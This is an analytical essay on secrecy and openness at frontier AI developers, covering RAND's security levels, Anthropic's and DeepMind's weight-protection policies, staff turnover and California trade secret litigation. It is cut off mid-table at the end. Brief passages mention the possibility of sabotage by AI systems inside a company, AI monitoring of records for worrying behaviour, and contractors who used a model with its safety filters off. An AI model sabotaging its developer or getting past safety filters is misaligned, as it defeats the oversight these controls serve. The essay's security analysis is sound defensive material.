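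A more serious problem with applying this to AI is that patents miss inventions that companies keep secret. If non-competes make secrets safer, companies might patent less while inventing just as much. Both teams checked for this. Johnson and colleagues found that patenting also fell in pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where companies patent nearly everything because competitors can copy the product. They detected no change in how often companies reported having valuable trade secrets. Reinmuth and Rockall found that the productivity of publicly traded firms, which is measured without patents, fell by about 6% after five years. The drop in patenting therefore probably reflects some real loss of invention, although part of it could come from companies keeping more inventions secret.

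Companies that hold on to staff gain partly at the staff's expense. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement of noncompete agreements lowered earnings and job mobility, including for workers across state borders.

### How far the results reach

These percentages may not supply the missing estimate of how much secrecy would slow AI developers. Aschenbrenner guessed 10%. If the true figure were 15%, his argument would survive in some circumstances. After two years, the Americans would still be a little over eight months ahead of a rival who can manage half of their original speed without stolen insights, but about a month behind a rival who can manage 90% of it.

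But a 15% fall in patents is not the same as a 15% fall in the rate of progress, and the laws in these studies are far milder than what Aschenbrenner proposed. Compartmentalization stops colleagues on neighboring teams from talking to each other, which these laws don't do. Defense-style secrecy could easily slow research more than a change in non-compete law, but we can't estimate how much more from these studies.

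Most insider controls are also compatible with these results. A developer could accept every result and still require two people to approve any copying of model weights, since that rule has almost no effect on who can change jobs. The evidence counts mainly against controls that tie people to one employer, and less directly against those that stop knowledge from spreading between teams.

I think the most important objection from the security side is that, in all of these studies, the company that gains from a leak is usually another American company, and its gain is counted as a benefit. None of the studies estimates the harm from theft by a hostile state, or had to consider inventions that become more dangerous as more people have them. If a technique makes it much easier to build a model that can carry out cyberattacks, the spread of that technique is part of the harm.

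### What wartime secrecy cost

The closest evidence on government secrecy comes from the Second World War. The economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US patent office issued on more than 11,000 patent applications. Each order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The orders were most common in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

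Gross found that the secrecy orders reduced later invention that built on the suppressed work and made the suppressed inventions harder to bring to market. This evidence for openness comes from a setting with a real enemy. He also found that the program seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view, so someone who favors secrecy can fairly argue that slower follow-on invention was an acceptable tradeoff in 1943.

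The comparison has some weaknesses. Officials picked the inventions they thought most sensitive, so inventions with and without orders may have differed in other ways. Patent applicants also give the government a written description of a finished invention. An AI researcher with a useful idea does not have to file anything, so the government would have no obvious moment to issue an order.

### Applying the argument to AI

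Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a well-known version of the argument in a July 2024 letter defending the release of model weights. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because adversaries are good at espionage and most technology companies are far from able to stop it. He argued that it would mainly keep the models from startups, universities and smaller companies. Meta had a commercial reason to take this position because, unlike its competitors, it did not rely on selling access to models for revenue. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

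Others have continued to defend openness. In August 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for better-funded American open models. He worried that researchers build on whatever open models are available, and that the best of these increasingly came from China. The White House also encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan, published a month earlier, partly for their value to academic research. In the same plan, it told agencies to help AI developers protect their work from insider threats. These two aims are compatible if the government thinks some AI work should be open and some should not, but then somebody has to decide which work to protect.

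These are mostly arguments for releasing models, and they only partly overlap with the case for letting researchers change jobs and discuss their work. A company can publish its weights while keeping its training methods secret, and it can lose those methods when staff leave even if it has published neither.

Hegseth's "speed wins" memo suggests that some in government also believe speed protects a lead better than secrecy, although a slogan in a military strategy isn't evidence about leaks. The better argument is that many insights lose value as the field moves on, so a developer that slows down to guard this year's techniques may have fewer worth guarding next year. Advocates of tighter security answer that a rival who steals continuously always has this year's techniques too. Sun could stay ahead of competitors who had to wait for each machine to go on sale, but it would have had a harder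 time against one with a source inside its design team.

Whether openness benefits the American companies therefore depends largely on where the leaks go. In the earlier example, the five developers each have 30 techniques, compared with ten under perfect secrecy. A foreign rival might also find ten of its own and share none. If a tenth of the 50 techniques the Americans found reach the rival, it has 15, and the Americans are far ahead because of openness. If half reach it, it has 35, more than any American company.

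Gilson distinguishes information from tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge tends to stay local because it moves with people, and most people who change jobs don't leave the country. If the valuable part of AI research is mostly experience, such as a feel for which training runs will fail and why, then free movement between American developers helps them much more than it helps a foreign state. If it is mostly ideas that can be explained quickly, distance gives little protection. Harris and Harris's interviewees thought one expert could explain a major insight to another in ten minutes, which could be done just as well by phone to someone in Beijing.

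AI developers clearly have both kinds of knowledge, but I don't know of any study that measures the proportions. The example also leaves out a side effect of movement between companies. Once five companies know a compact idea, a foreign intelligence service only needs to get into the least careful one to steal it.

Defenders of openness can reply that strict controls might fail anyway. A developer could slow its research, lose some of its best people and still have a spy on staff. This reply is fairly persuasive for ordinary commercial techniques, where the loss from any one leak is limited and the benefits of staff mobility add up over years. It is much less persuasive for a secret that could do severe damage after a single theft, because even a modest reduction in the chance of losing it may justify slowing research considerably.

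## The view that controls should be graded by asset and adversary

On the graded view, a developer would guard its model weights closely, protect a few algorithmic insights according to who might want them, and accept that a lot of its other knowledge will leak. The hard part is deciding which secrets justify protection. This view is compatible with both Aschenbrenner's claim that a hostile state could do serious damage with the right secret and Gilson's claim that an industry can benefit when ordinary know-how circulates.

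RAND has worked out the most detailed version of this view. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, describes five classes of attacker and a level of security to match each. Setting these levels was fairly simple for weights because a company can say exactly where they are. Even at the second-lowest level, the company keeps them only on servers, not laptops, which removes many of the ways to lose them. In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and added defenses for insights, which they think may be impossible to isolate completely.

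A company can use their framework to look up roughly what it would take to keep a particular insight from a particular kind of attacker. They take no position on which insights deserve protection, and they expect companies to choose different levels for different assets. In their example, a company protects its weights well enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers but protects its insights only to the second of the five levels, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

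### How RAND set the levels

Ten of RAND's 20 experts attended the two-day workshop, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts answered yes or no to whether each method of attack was feasible and whether defenders could counter it, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels that looked too weak or too strong, and adjusted those levels. Eight interviews and comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, led to further changes.

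The final list has 44 attack methods, 38 of which come from the 2024 report. Most of the six new ones involve conversation or observation, such as a former employee talking or a stranger reading a researcher's screen.

This is a careful way to collect opinions, but nobody tested ISL3 protections by attacking a company that had them, or compared leaks at companies with different controls. Eight of the panelists specialized in security engineering or leadership, three in human intelligence and three in hardware security, but only one was an expert in AI research. So the panel probably knew much more about what the controls could stop than about how they would affect a research team.

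### Which insights to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list properties that make an insight easy to leak, such as its small size, and two that affect how much a thief gains from it. Transferability is how well the technique works on other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long the technique stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

If a rival would find a technique unaided in six months, even perfect secrecy delays that rival by only six months. The strictest facilities can take years to build, so a developer can't wait until it makes a discovery to start building one. It has to guess in advance whether it will have secrets worth that much protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend early planning for this reason.

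It also matters who could use the insight. A new method for training large models is of little direct use to a group without much computing power. But if a method improves a finished model with little computing power, a small team could apply it to a model that anyone can download. A developer might therefore guard the training method mainly against states and large competitors, and the improvement method against much weaker groups as well. This reasoning has limits, because a thief who can't use an insight can sell it to someone who can.

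A developer then has to use these judgments to divide its information into compartments. One option in the RAND report is to separate techniques that improve AI in general from techniques specific to dangerous capabilities. This option seems to fit the graded view best, because most researchers could keep sharing most of their work. But a general improvement in training can also make a model better at dangerous tasks, so the two kinds of technique would sometimes be hard to separate.

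### What each level asks of staff

The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL4 also does everything in the rows above it. The table covers only the main measures that affect people.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | New measures for staff | Familiar from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Nondisclosure agreements that explicitly cover insights | Ordinary business |
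| ISL2 | One skilled professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Security training, formal exit procedures, whistleblower protection, informal need-to-know | Defense (need-to-know) |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Background screening, spot checks, software that flags unusual behavior, formal compartments | Defense (compartments) |
| ISL4 | 100 people with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, mandatory vacations, job rotation, publication review, travel approval, disclosure of risky relationships, searches on leaving secure areas | Banking (dual control, mandatory leave) and defense (publication review, exit searches) |
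| ISL5 | 1,000 people with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's resources | Clearances or an equivalent, no remote work on insights, no one in two top compartments, possibly living on site | Defense (clearances) |

ISL3 covers both insiders and criminal syndicates, although a disgruntled employee has nothing like $1 million to spend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow the 2024 report in grouping them together, because robust protection against either requires a similar investment. But an employee who works secretly for a foreign intelligence service has a state's help, so a company worried about this would have to look at ISL4 or ISL5. Even at ISL4, such an employee remains difficult to find, and the main protection is that compartments limit what they can reach.

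The RAND scheme introduces mandatory leave later than a banker might expect. Banks require it of ordinary wire transfer staff, whereas RAND adds it only at ISL4, among the defenses against states. The difference makes sense if leave catches common frauds at a bank with little disruption, but disrupts a research team and catches little there. RAND's version applies to staff with high-level privileges. Leave could work fairly well for administrators, because one who has been hiding unauthorized access may have to keep covering it up, much as a trader has to keep hiding a loss. It would do much less about a researcher who once described an idea to a friend, because that leak needs no continuing cover-up.

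Two-person access has a similar limit. It can control who opens a file, but two people who already know a technique can talk about it anywhere. At ISL5, the company therefore forbids staff from discussing protected insights outside approved areas, even in private. That rule depends heavily on staff choosing to obey it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to place little burden on developers, and think many may already meet them. Staff would start to notice the controls at ISL3, because they could no longer use their own devices for AI research or plug in USB drives, and would need permission to enter code-named compartments. Defense contractors and other regulated companies still manage restrictions of this kind.

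From ISL4 upward, the measures "are likely to reshape how organizations operate". Staff could work remotely only from approved fixed locations and would need approval before traveling abroad. At ISL5, they would work only in secure buildings. Only people within a single country's clearance system would have access, and they could not routinely share information with foreign colleagues. A company probably couldn't do all of this without a government's help. The top level is therefore roughly what Aschenbrenner wanted, but for a much smaller set of secrets.

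### Where the experts disagreed

The experts shared a worry about human sources and agreed that protecting insights required fairly sophisticated compartmentalization. They also had similar ideas about what belonged in ISL1 and ISL2.

The experts disagreed about physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought they were essential for defending against a state.

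An outsider can't easily settle this. Intelligence veterans may know of secret operations, which is a good reason to listen to them, but nobody else can check that evidence. They may also be used to precautions that few commercial companies could afford. Most of the disputed measures apply only at ISL4 or above, so a developer that isn't trying to stop a state can leave the question open.

The wider dispute was about whether strong security was worth its cost for a particular company. Experts on both sides generally accepted that it would be expensive and that it was needed to stop the strongest attackers. This is close to the disagreement over Aschenbrenner's guess of a 10% slowdown, and the workshop didn't produce a better number. It produced informed advice about which controls to choose for a given aim, but no estimate of how many leaks they would prevent.

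### Why weights come first in practice

Anthropic has put its most concrete controls on weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security half of the standard, which involved more than 100 new controls. At the time, about 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or closely related roles.

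One of the controls is two-party authorization, which works much like a bank's dual control. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. An outsider who takes over one employee's account still needs a second person's approval.

The more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic explained that this is useful because the weights are so large that sending them through a narrow connection takes long enough for somebody to notice and block the transfer. It described its first limits as preliminary and did not give a figure.

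Suppose a developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second. Transferring the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would then take about 18.5 days. Without the cap, a 10-gigabit connection would transfer them in less than half an hour.

If the secret is a 3,000-character description of a training technique, it is about 24,000 bits and passes through the capped connection in 2.4 milliseconds. Even a training pipeline with 30,000 lines of code, averaging 40 characters each, takes only about one second. To delay the short description for 18.5 days, the developer would have to cut the connection to roughly one bit per minute. Someone could still read the description aloud in three or four minutes.

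This explains why a developer might start with weights even if it agreed with Aschenbrenner that insights matter more. It can protect weights with controls that most researchers rarely notice. The developer then risks measuring its security by the asset that is easiest to protect. It could meet a demanding standard for weights while the methods behind its next model leak steadily.

In October 2024 plans that remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed protecting insights through several internal clearance levels, compartments, and limits on which employees could see training techniques. It also planned research tools that would let staff work without direct access to weights. These plans were explicitly non-binding, and they define success much less specifically than the standard for weights does.

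### Which insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights and can't request any, while a sophisticated insider has continuing access or can request it for a limited time. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions therefore counts as sophisticated, even though a more skilled hacker in the marketing department who lacks them does not.

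Anthropic still has controls on employees with access, including two-party authorization. But after the change, it could meet its standard without showing that these controls would stop those employees.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, explains the change. ASL-3 was a response to the risk that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this danger required many people to have the model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen if someone found a reliable way around the safeguards than if someone stole the weights. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few were capable of such a theft. The standard also addressed sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally didn't depend on theft.

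This is the kind of graded reasoning RAND recommends, because Anthropic asked which attacker mattered for which harm. But although a company can fix a flaw it discovers in its safeguards, it can't recall weights that a thief has published. One theft could give many people the unguarded model, so the small number of possible thieves is less reassuring than Anthropic's argument suggests. The argument also covers only catastrophic misuse. It would do little to reassure someone worried about China catching up, because even a single buyer would matter to them.

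Critics also pointed out that Anthropic's standard still covered outside criminals, who often get in by taking over an employee's account. They argued that a company that can't withstand a malicious employee may struggle to withstand these criminals too. They also asked whether staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft counted as insiders, since Anthropic's models run in data centers those companies own.

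An Anthropic employee replied that the May change had put this threat outside the standard, and that the main concern for models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. The employee had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the text referred to systems that process them. This leaves the scope of the exclusion unclear, because counting people with access to those systems could add many people at the cloud companies to the excluded group.

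### What Anthropic's 2026 policy changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The new versions separate what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses to add protections while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. It therefore doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

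Those recommendations become much stricter once AI systems can do the work of a developer's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic thinks developers will then probably need security at around SL4 on RAND's scale for weights. It also thinks they should be able to argue that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could get significant help in causing a catastrophe, even with the greatest possible access. This goes further than many corporate security programs, in which the security team reports to the chief executive.

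Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search the records for worrying behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious research into protecting itself from the best-resourced attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had begun two such projects by April 2026.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one. This is a fair criticism of any graded system that a company runs for itself. The company chooses the asset, the attacker and the level, and it can relax any of these choices when the work proves hard. Banks have less of this freedom because examiners can disagree with them.

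Anthropic has also started to restrict more information internally. It regularly publishes redacted risk reports, and it used to share the full versions with all staff who held its standard internal clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised the full versions to at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic said some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter compartments, especially as the company grew.

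Besides slowing research, restricting access leaves fewer people who could notice that a public report is misleading. Anthropic relies partly on employees who have read the complete report to object if that happens. Two hundred readers is still a lot, but a developer at ISL5 might have only a handful of people who could see all the relevant information, and most of them would probably be executives.

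Weight controls also don't cover people who misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. They took no weights, so weight security did not fail, but they had the unguarded access that ASL-3 was meant to prevent.

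### How Google DeepMind grades its security

Google DeepMind grades security mainly by what a model can do. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly at RAND's SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The SL4 recommendation is close to Anthropic's, although the two companies define the threshold differently.

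Both companies concentrate on the theft of weights, and both raise the security level as models become more dangerous. This works for weights because the danger comes from the model itself, but it works less well for insights, since researchers may develop a technique years before anyone uses it to train a dangerous model. By the time a model's test results trigger the higher level, many people may already know how the company built it, and some of them may have left. Aschenbrenner's case for protecting insights early is strongest on this point.

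Estimates of developers' current security levels are rough. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts frontier AI companies at about SL3, slightly above Thiergart's impression from 2025. SL3 should stop insiders as well as criminal groups. The contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview is some reason to doubt that every developer has reached SL3, although it involved access to the model and not theft of its weights.

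### The main weakness of grading

People who want defense-style secrecy can object that a developer rarely knows which idea will matter. When researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, few people could have predicted what it would lead to. If a company protects an insight only after seeing its value, dozens of people may already know it and several documents may already contain it. A company could restrict everything at first and relax the rules later, but then it would bear most of the burden that grading was supposed to avoid.

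People who favor openness have the opposite worry, that managers will classify too much. Managers may be blamed for a leak if they leave an important technique unprotected, but it is hard to blame them for an invention that never happened because two teams didn't talk. A developer could counter this by setting an expiry date on every restriction, based on the information's shelf life, and requiring someone to justify each renewal.

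Both objections seem partly right, and they count more against the upper levels than the lower ones. ISL2 is undemanding enough that a developer who misjudges the value of an insight loses little. At ISL4, the developer loses a lot by judging that value either too high or too low. The case for grading is therefore good for weights and for ordinary precautions with insights, but much less certain for the few ideas that a state would try very hard to steal.

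The levels also do little to stop departing employees from taking insights with them, which is the most ordinary way for insights to leave a company. RAND's experts thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees. Yet none of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for insights would stop a researcher from resigning and joining a competitor. At ISL2, the company collects the person's devices, closes their accounts and reminds them of their nondisclosure agreement.

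## Can a departing researcher be kept from using what they know?

A frontier AI developer in California can usually get its files back from a departing researcher, but it usually can't stop that person from starting similar work at a rival the following week. The researcher must still keep the old employer's trade secrets. However, an employer that suspects a breach has to show what the rival obtained or did, which is difficult if the secrets were shared in conversation, because that leaves very little evidence.

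### How often people leave

Developers rarely publish turnover figures. The most widely quoted estimates come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through a database built largely from public profiles. In May 2025 it estimated that, among people hired at least two years earlier, 80% had stayed through their second year at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% of such staff leave Anthropic each year and about 18% leave OpenAI.

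These estimates are rough because they cover all staff, not just researchers, and some people are slow to update their profiles. They also predate the summer of 2025, when competition for researchers became much fiercer. At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg sent Meta's staff a memo naming 11 recruits to a new superintelligence group, seven of them from OpenAI. That summer, eight engineers and executives also left Elon Musk's xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

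Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If five people know it, the chance that none of them leaves is 0.9^5, or 59%. If 20 people know it, the chance is 0.9^20, or 12%. At the 18% rate implied for OpenAI, those chances fall to 37% and 2%.

Limiting a technique to a small group therefore helps a lot, but not for long. If 10% of people leave each year, a group of five has only a 21% chance of losing no one over three years. The odds also depend on how long the technique is worth protecting. If that is only six months, a group of 20 has a 35% chance of losing no one in that time.

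The weakest assumption here is that people leave independently, since they often leave together. Suppose that in one year out of ten a rival raids the team and each member has a 55% chance of leaving, while in every other year the chance is 5%. The average chance of leaving is still 10% a year, but the chance that nobody leaves a group of 20 in a given year rises from 12% with independent departures to 32%. In a raid year, however, about 11 of the 20 leave on average, and together they can probably rebuild most of what the team knew.

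The calculation leaves out some other things too:

- Rivals try hardest to recruit the people who know the most, so the average rate for a company probably understates the rate for its best-informed researchers.
- Replacements have to learn the secret. If two of the 20 leave each year and the company replaces them, 26 people have known it after three years.
- Many people who leave don't join a competitor, and many who do will keep quiet. Staff can also leak without leaving.

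### What California law lets an employer do

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. An AI developer that buys a startup can therefore enforce a noncompete against the founders who sold it, but not against engineers it hires in the ordinary way.

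In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected employers' argument that a narrow restraint was acceptable if it left the employee free to do most kinds of work in the field. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager, had agreed not to serve certain former clients for 18 months after leaving the accounting firm. The court held the restriction void even though he could have worked for anyone else. An AI developer therefore can't make a non-compete agreement enforceable by limiting it to, say, training large language models.

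Two state laws that took effect in 2024 went further. One makes non-competes unenforceable regardless of where and when the employee signed them, and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one. The other makes it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract. It also required employers to tell affected employees, including many former ones, by February 14, 2024 that their non-competes were void.

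Courts outside California don't have to follow its ban on non-competes. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, moved to California to work for a competitor. In September 2024 a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order enforcing his one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law, even in California. A researcher who signs a contract in another state and then moves to San Francisco may face a similar lawsuit.

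An employer without a valid non-compete might instead argue inevitable disclosure, the theory that a court can keep someone out of a job they could hardly do without using the old employer's secrets. PepsiCo won on this theory in 1995, when a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a former manager out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months. California's Court of Appeal rejected the theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about a sales executive who had moved to a competing lock maker. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specializes in these disputes, the court reasoned that the theory would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes.

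California's rejection of inevitable disclosure matters a great deal for algorithmic insights. The theory fits AI researchers about as well as it fits anyone, because a person who has spent two years improving a training method will think about that method at the next job. In California, however, the old employer has to wait for evidence of actual or threatened misuse.

Trade secret law still forbids a departing employee from taking secrets by improper means, disclosing them, or using them for a new employer, and the federal definition of a trade secret covers information held only in memory. A researcher who remembers the exact settings of an unreleased training run and types them into a rival's code could well be liable. One who has learned from many failed runs to spot a certain kind of instability early is probably just using skill, which the employer doesn't own. Much of what researchers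 know falls between these examples. Even knowledge of what fails can be a trade secret in principle, although it is hard to see how anyone could police Gilson's engineer, who steers a new employer away from a dead end.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also bars a judge from putting conditions on someone's new job merely because of what the person knows. There must be evidence of threatened misuse.

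Federal policy on non-competes has changed little. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule banning nearly all of them nationwide, but a Texas judge set it aside that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would pursue individual employers instead. So states still set most of the rules, which range from California's ban to a 2025 Florida law that lets employers bind some highly paid staff for up to four years.

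### When the secret is a file

xAI's dispute with one engineer shows how much an employer can do when it finds copied files. Xuechen Li joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. By xAI's account, as reported in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, he had access to components across the company's whole technology stack. xAI alleges that he uploaded its confidential files to personal storage on July 25, 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. Li has denied wrongdoing.

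xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 28, accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a state computer-access law and committing fraud. Five days later Judge Rita Lin granted most of what the company wanted. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), she told Li to:

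- hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that specialists could find and remove xAI's information;
- return any papers and list every place where he had kept such information;
- take no role involving generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone;
- avoid talking about generative AI with a competitor's staff until then.

The last two conditions look a lot like a non-compete, but they depended on the files and would end when Li no longer had them. The order was due to expire after five weeks unless the court extended it. A judge can order someone to delete a file and have an expert check that it was deleted, but cannot do the same for something a researcher remembers.

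OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer. Federal prosecutors had begun investigating him, which complicated the civil case because anything he gave xAI might help the prosecutors. His lawyer conceded that the court would issue a restraining order but raised his right against self-incrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI's suit against him was still pending in June 2026.

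Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who turned source files into PDFs, joined the company in 2019. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) describes the material as covering Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

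In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, as the espionage law requires. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

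Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered restitution of more than $189,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network.

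The outcome gives some support to people who think companies need more help from the state. Google had the files, the upload records and the FBI's help, but the theft went on for about a year before anyone stopped it, and the sentence was under a year. But the August ruling makes the prosecution weaker support for defense-style secrecy, because it is no longer a proven case of espionage for China.

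### When the secret is an idea

In September 2025, a month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI. It claimed that OpenAI had organized that summer's departures to obtain xAI's secrets. This was a much harder case to make, and Judge Lin, who was also handling the case against Li, dismissed it twice.

xAI's first problem was that its best evidence concerned other people. It alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code, and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied files to a personal device. Both had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through an encrypted messaging app. Two more former employees had kept work chats on their own devices, and another had tried, without success, to open an xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI.

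In her order of February 24, 2026, Lin accepted that xAI might have a case against a couple of these people. But xAI had sued only OpenAI, and had alleged nothing to suggest that OpenAI told them to take anything or that they used what they took once they worked there. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote. Otherwise, a company would risk liability every time it hired someone who had improperly kept a file, even with no sign that the company had used the information.

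xAI's success against Li made this case harder. As Beck Reed Riden point out, the restraining order kept Li from ever starting at OpenAI, so xAI couldn't plausibly say that he had put its secrets to use there.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. The company had asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). This requirement is normal but hard to meet when the evidence is on a competitor's servers. A company generally can't compel a rival to hand over records until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and the complaint may not survive without those records.

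The new version, filed in March, focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, rather than on files. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other methods for improving a model after its initial training, and that it wanted to learn what Li knew about them. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI linked this claim to the July 2025 release of its model Grok 4, which it said OpenAI's forthcoming update could not match on complex reasoning.

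On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend. Inducing theft means encouraging someone to reveal a secret, but a candidate asked about past work can explain what problem they worked on, what they were responsible for and how it turned out without revealing anything confidential. Lin called questions about past work "a routine part of the hiring process" (quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI*, 2026). She thought treating them as inducement could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's previous job.

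Even if Li did reveal something confidential in the presentation, xAI had also offered no facts suggesting that the OpenAI engineers who heard it knew he was doing so. A listener often can't tell whether a clever idea is a secret, a published result or something the candidate recently thought of.

Lin left open whether any secrets changed hands, ruling only that xAI hadn't alleged enough to find out. OpenAI has always denied acquiring any. The ruling covers the situation that RAND's experts worried about most, a knowledgeable person talking to someone who would like to know. It suggests that a company can ask a rival's researcher a lot of technical questions as long as it doesn't ask for anything confidential. Beck Reed Riden lists facts that might have saved the case, such as a recruiter's explicit instruction to bring confidential material, a job offer that depended on it, or signs of the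 stolen information in OpenAI's products. A moderately careful company would avoid the first two, and outsiders would struggle to detect the third.

xAI, which Musk has since merged into SpaceX, filed a notice of appeal on July 13, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, could still revive the suit. OpenAI has asked for about $1 million in legal fees, and argues that xAI sued in bad faith (Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) covers the request). OpenAI also faces a similar suit from Apple, which The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* describes as turning on almost identical questions about when hiring becomes theft.

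Plaintiffs in other industries have sometimes proved use indirectly. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, WeRide persuaded a California judge that a startup had used its code, partly because the startup showed advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. In a case about design software, the defendant's product had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's. These arguments would be harder to make about a frontier model, because every leading developer releases better models every few months anyway, and even the people who build a model often can't say which change produced which ability.

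### What employers use instead

Since developers in California can't forbid the move, they have to make it slower or less attractive, or make the person more careful afterwards.

| Measure | Where it is lawful | What it can hold back |
|---|---|---|
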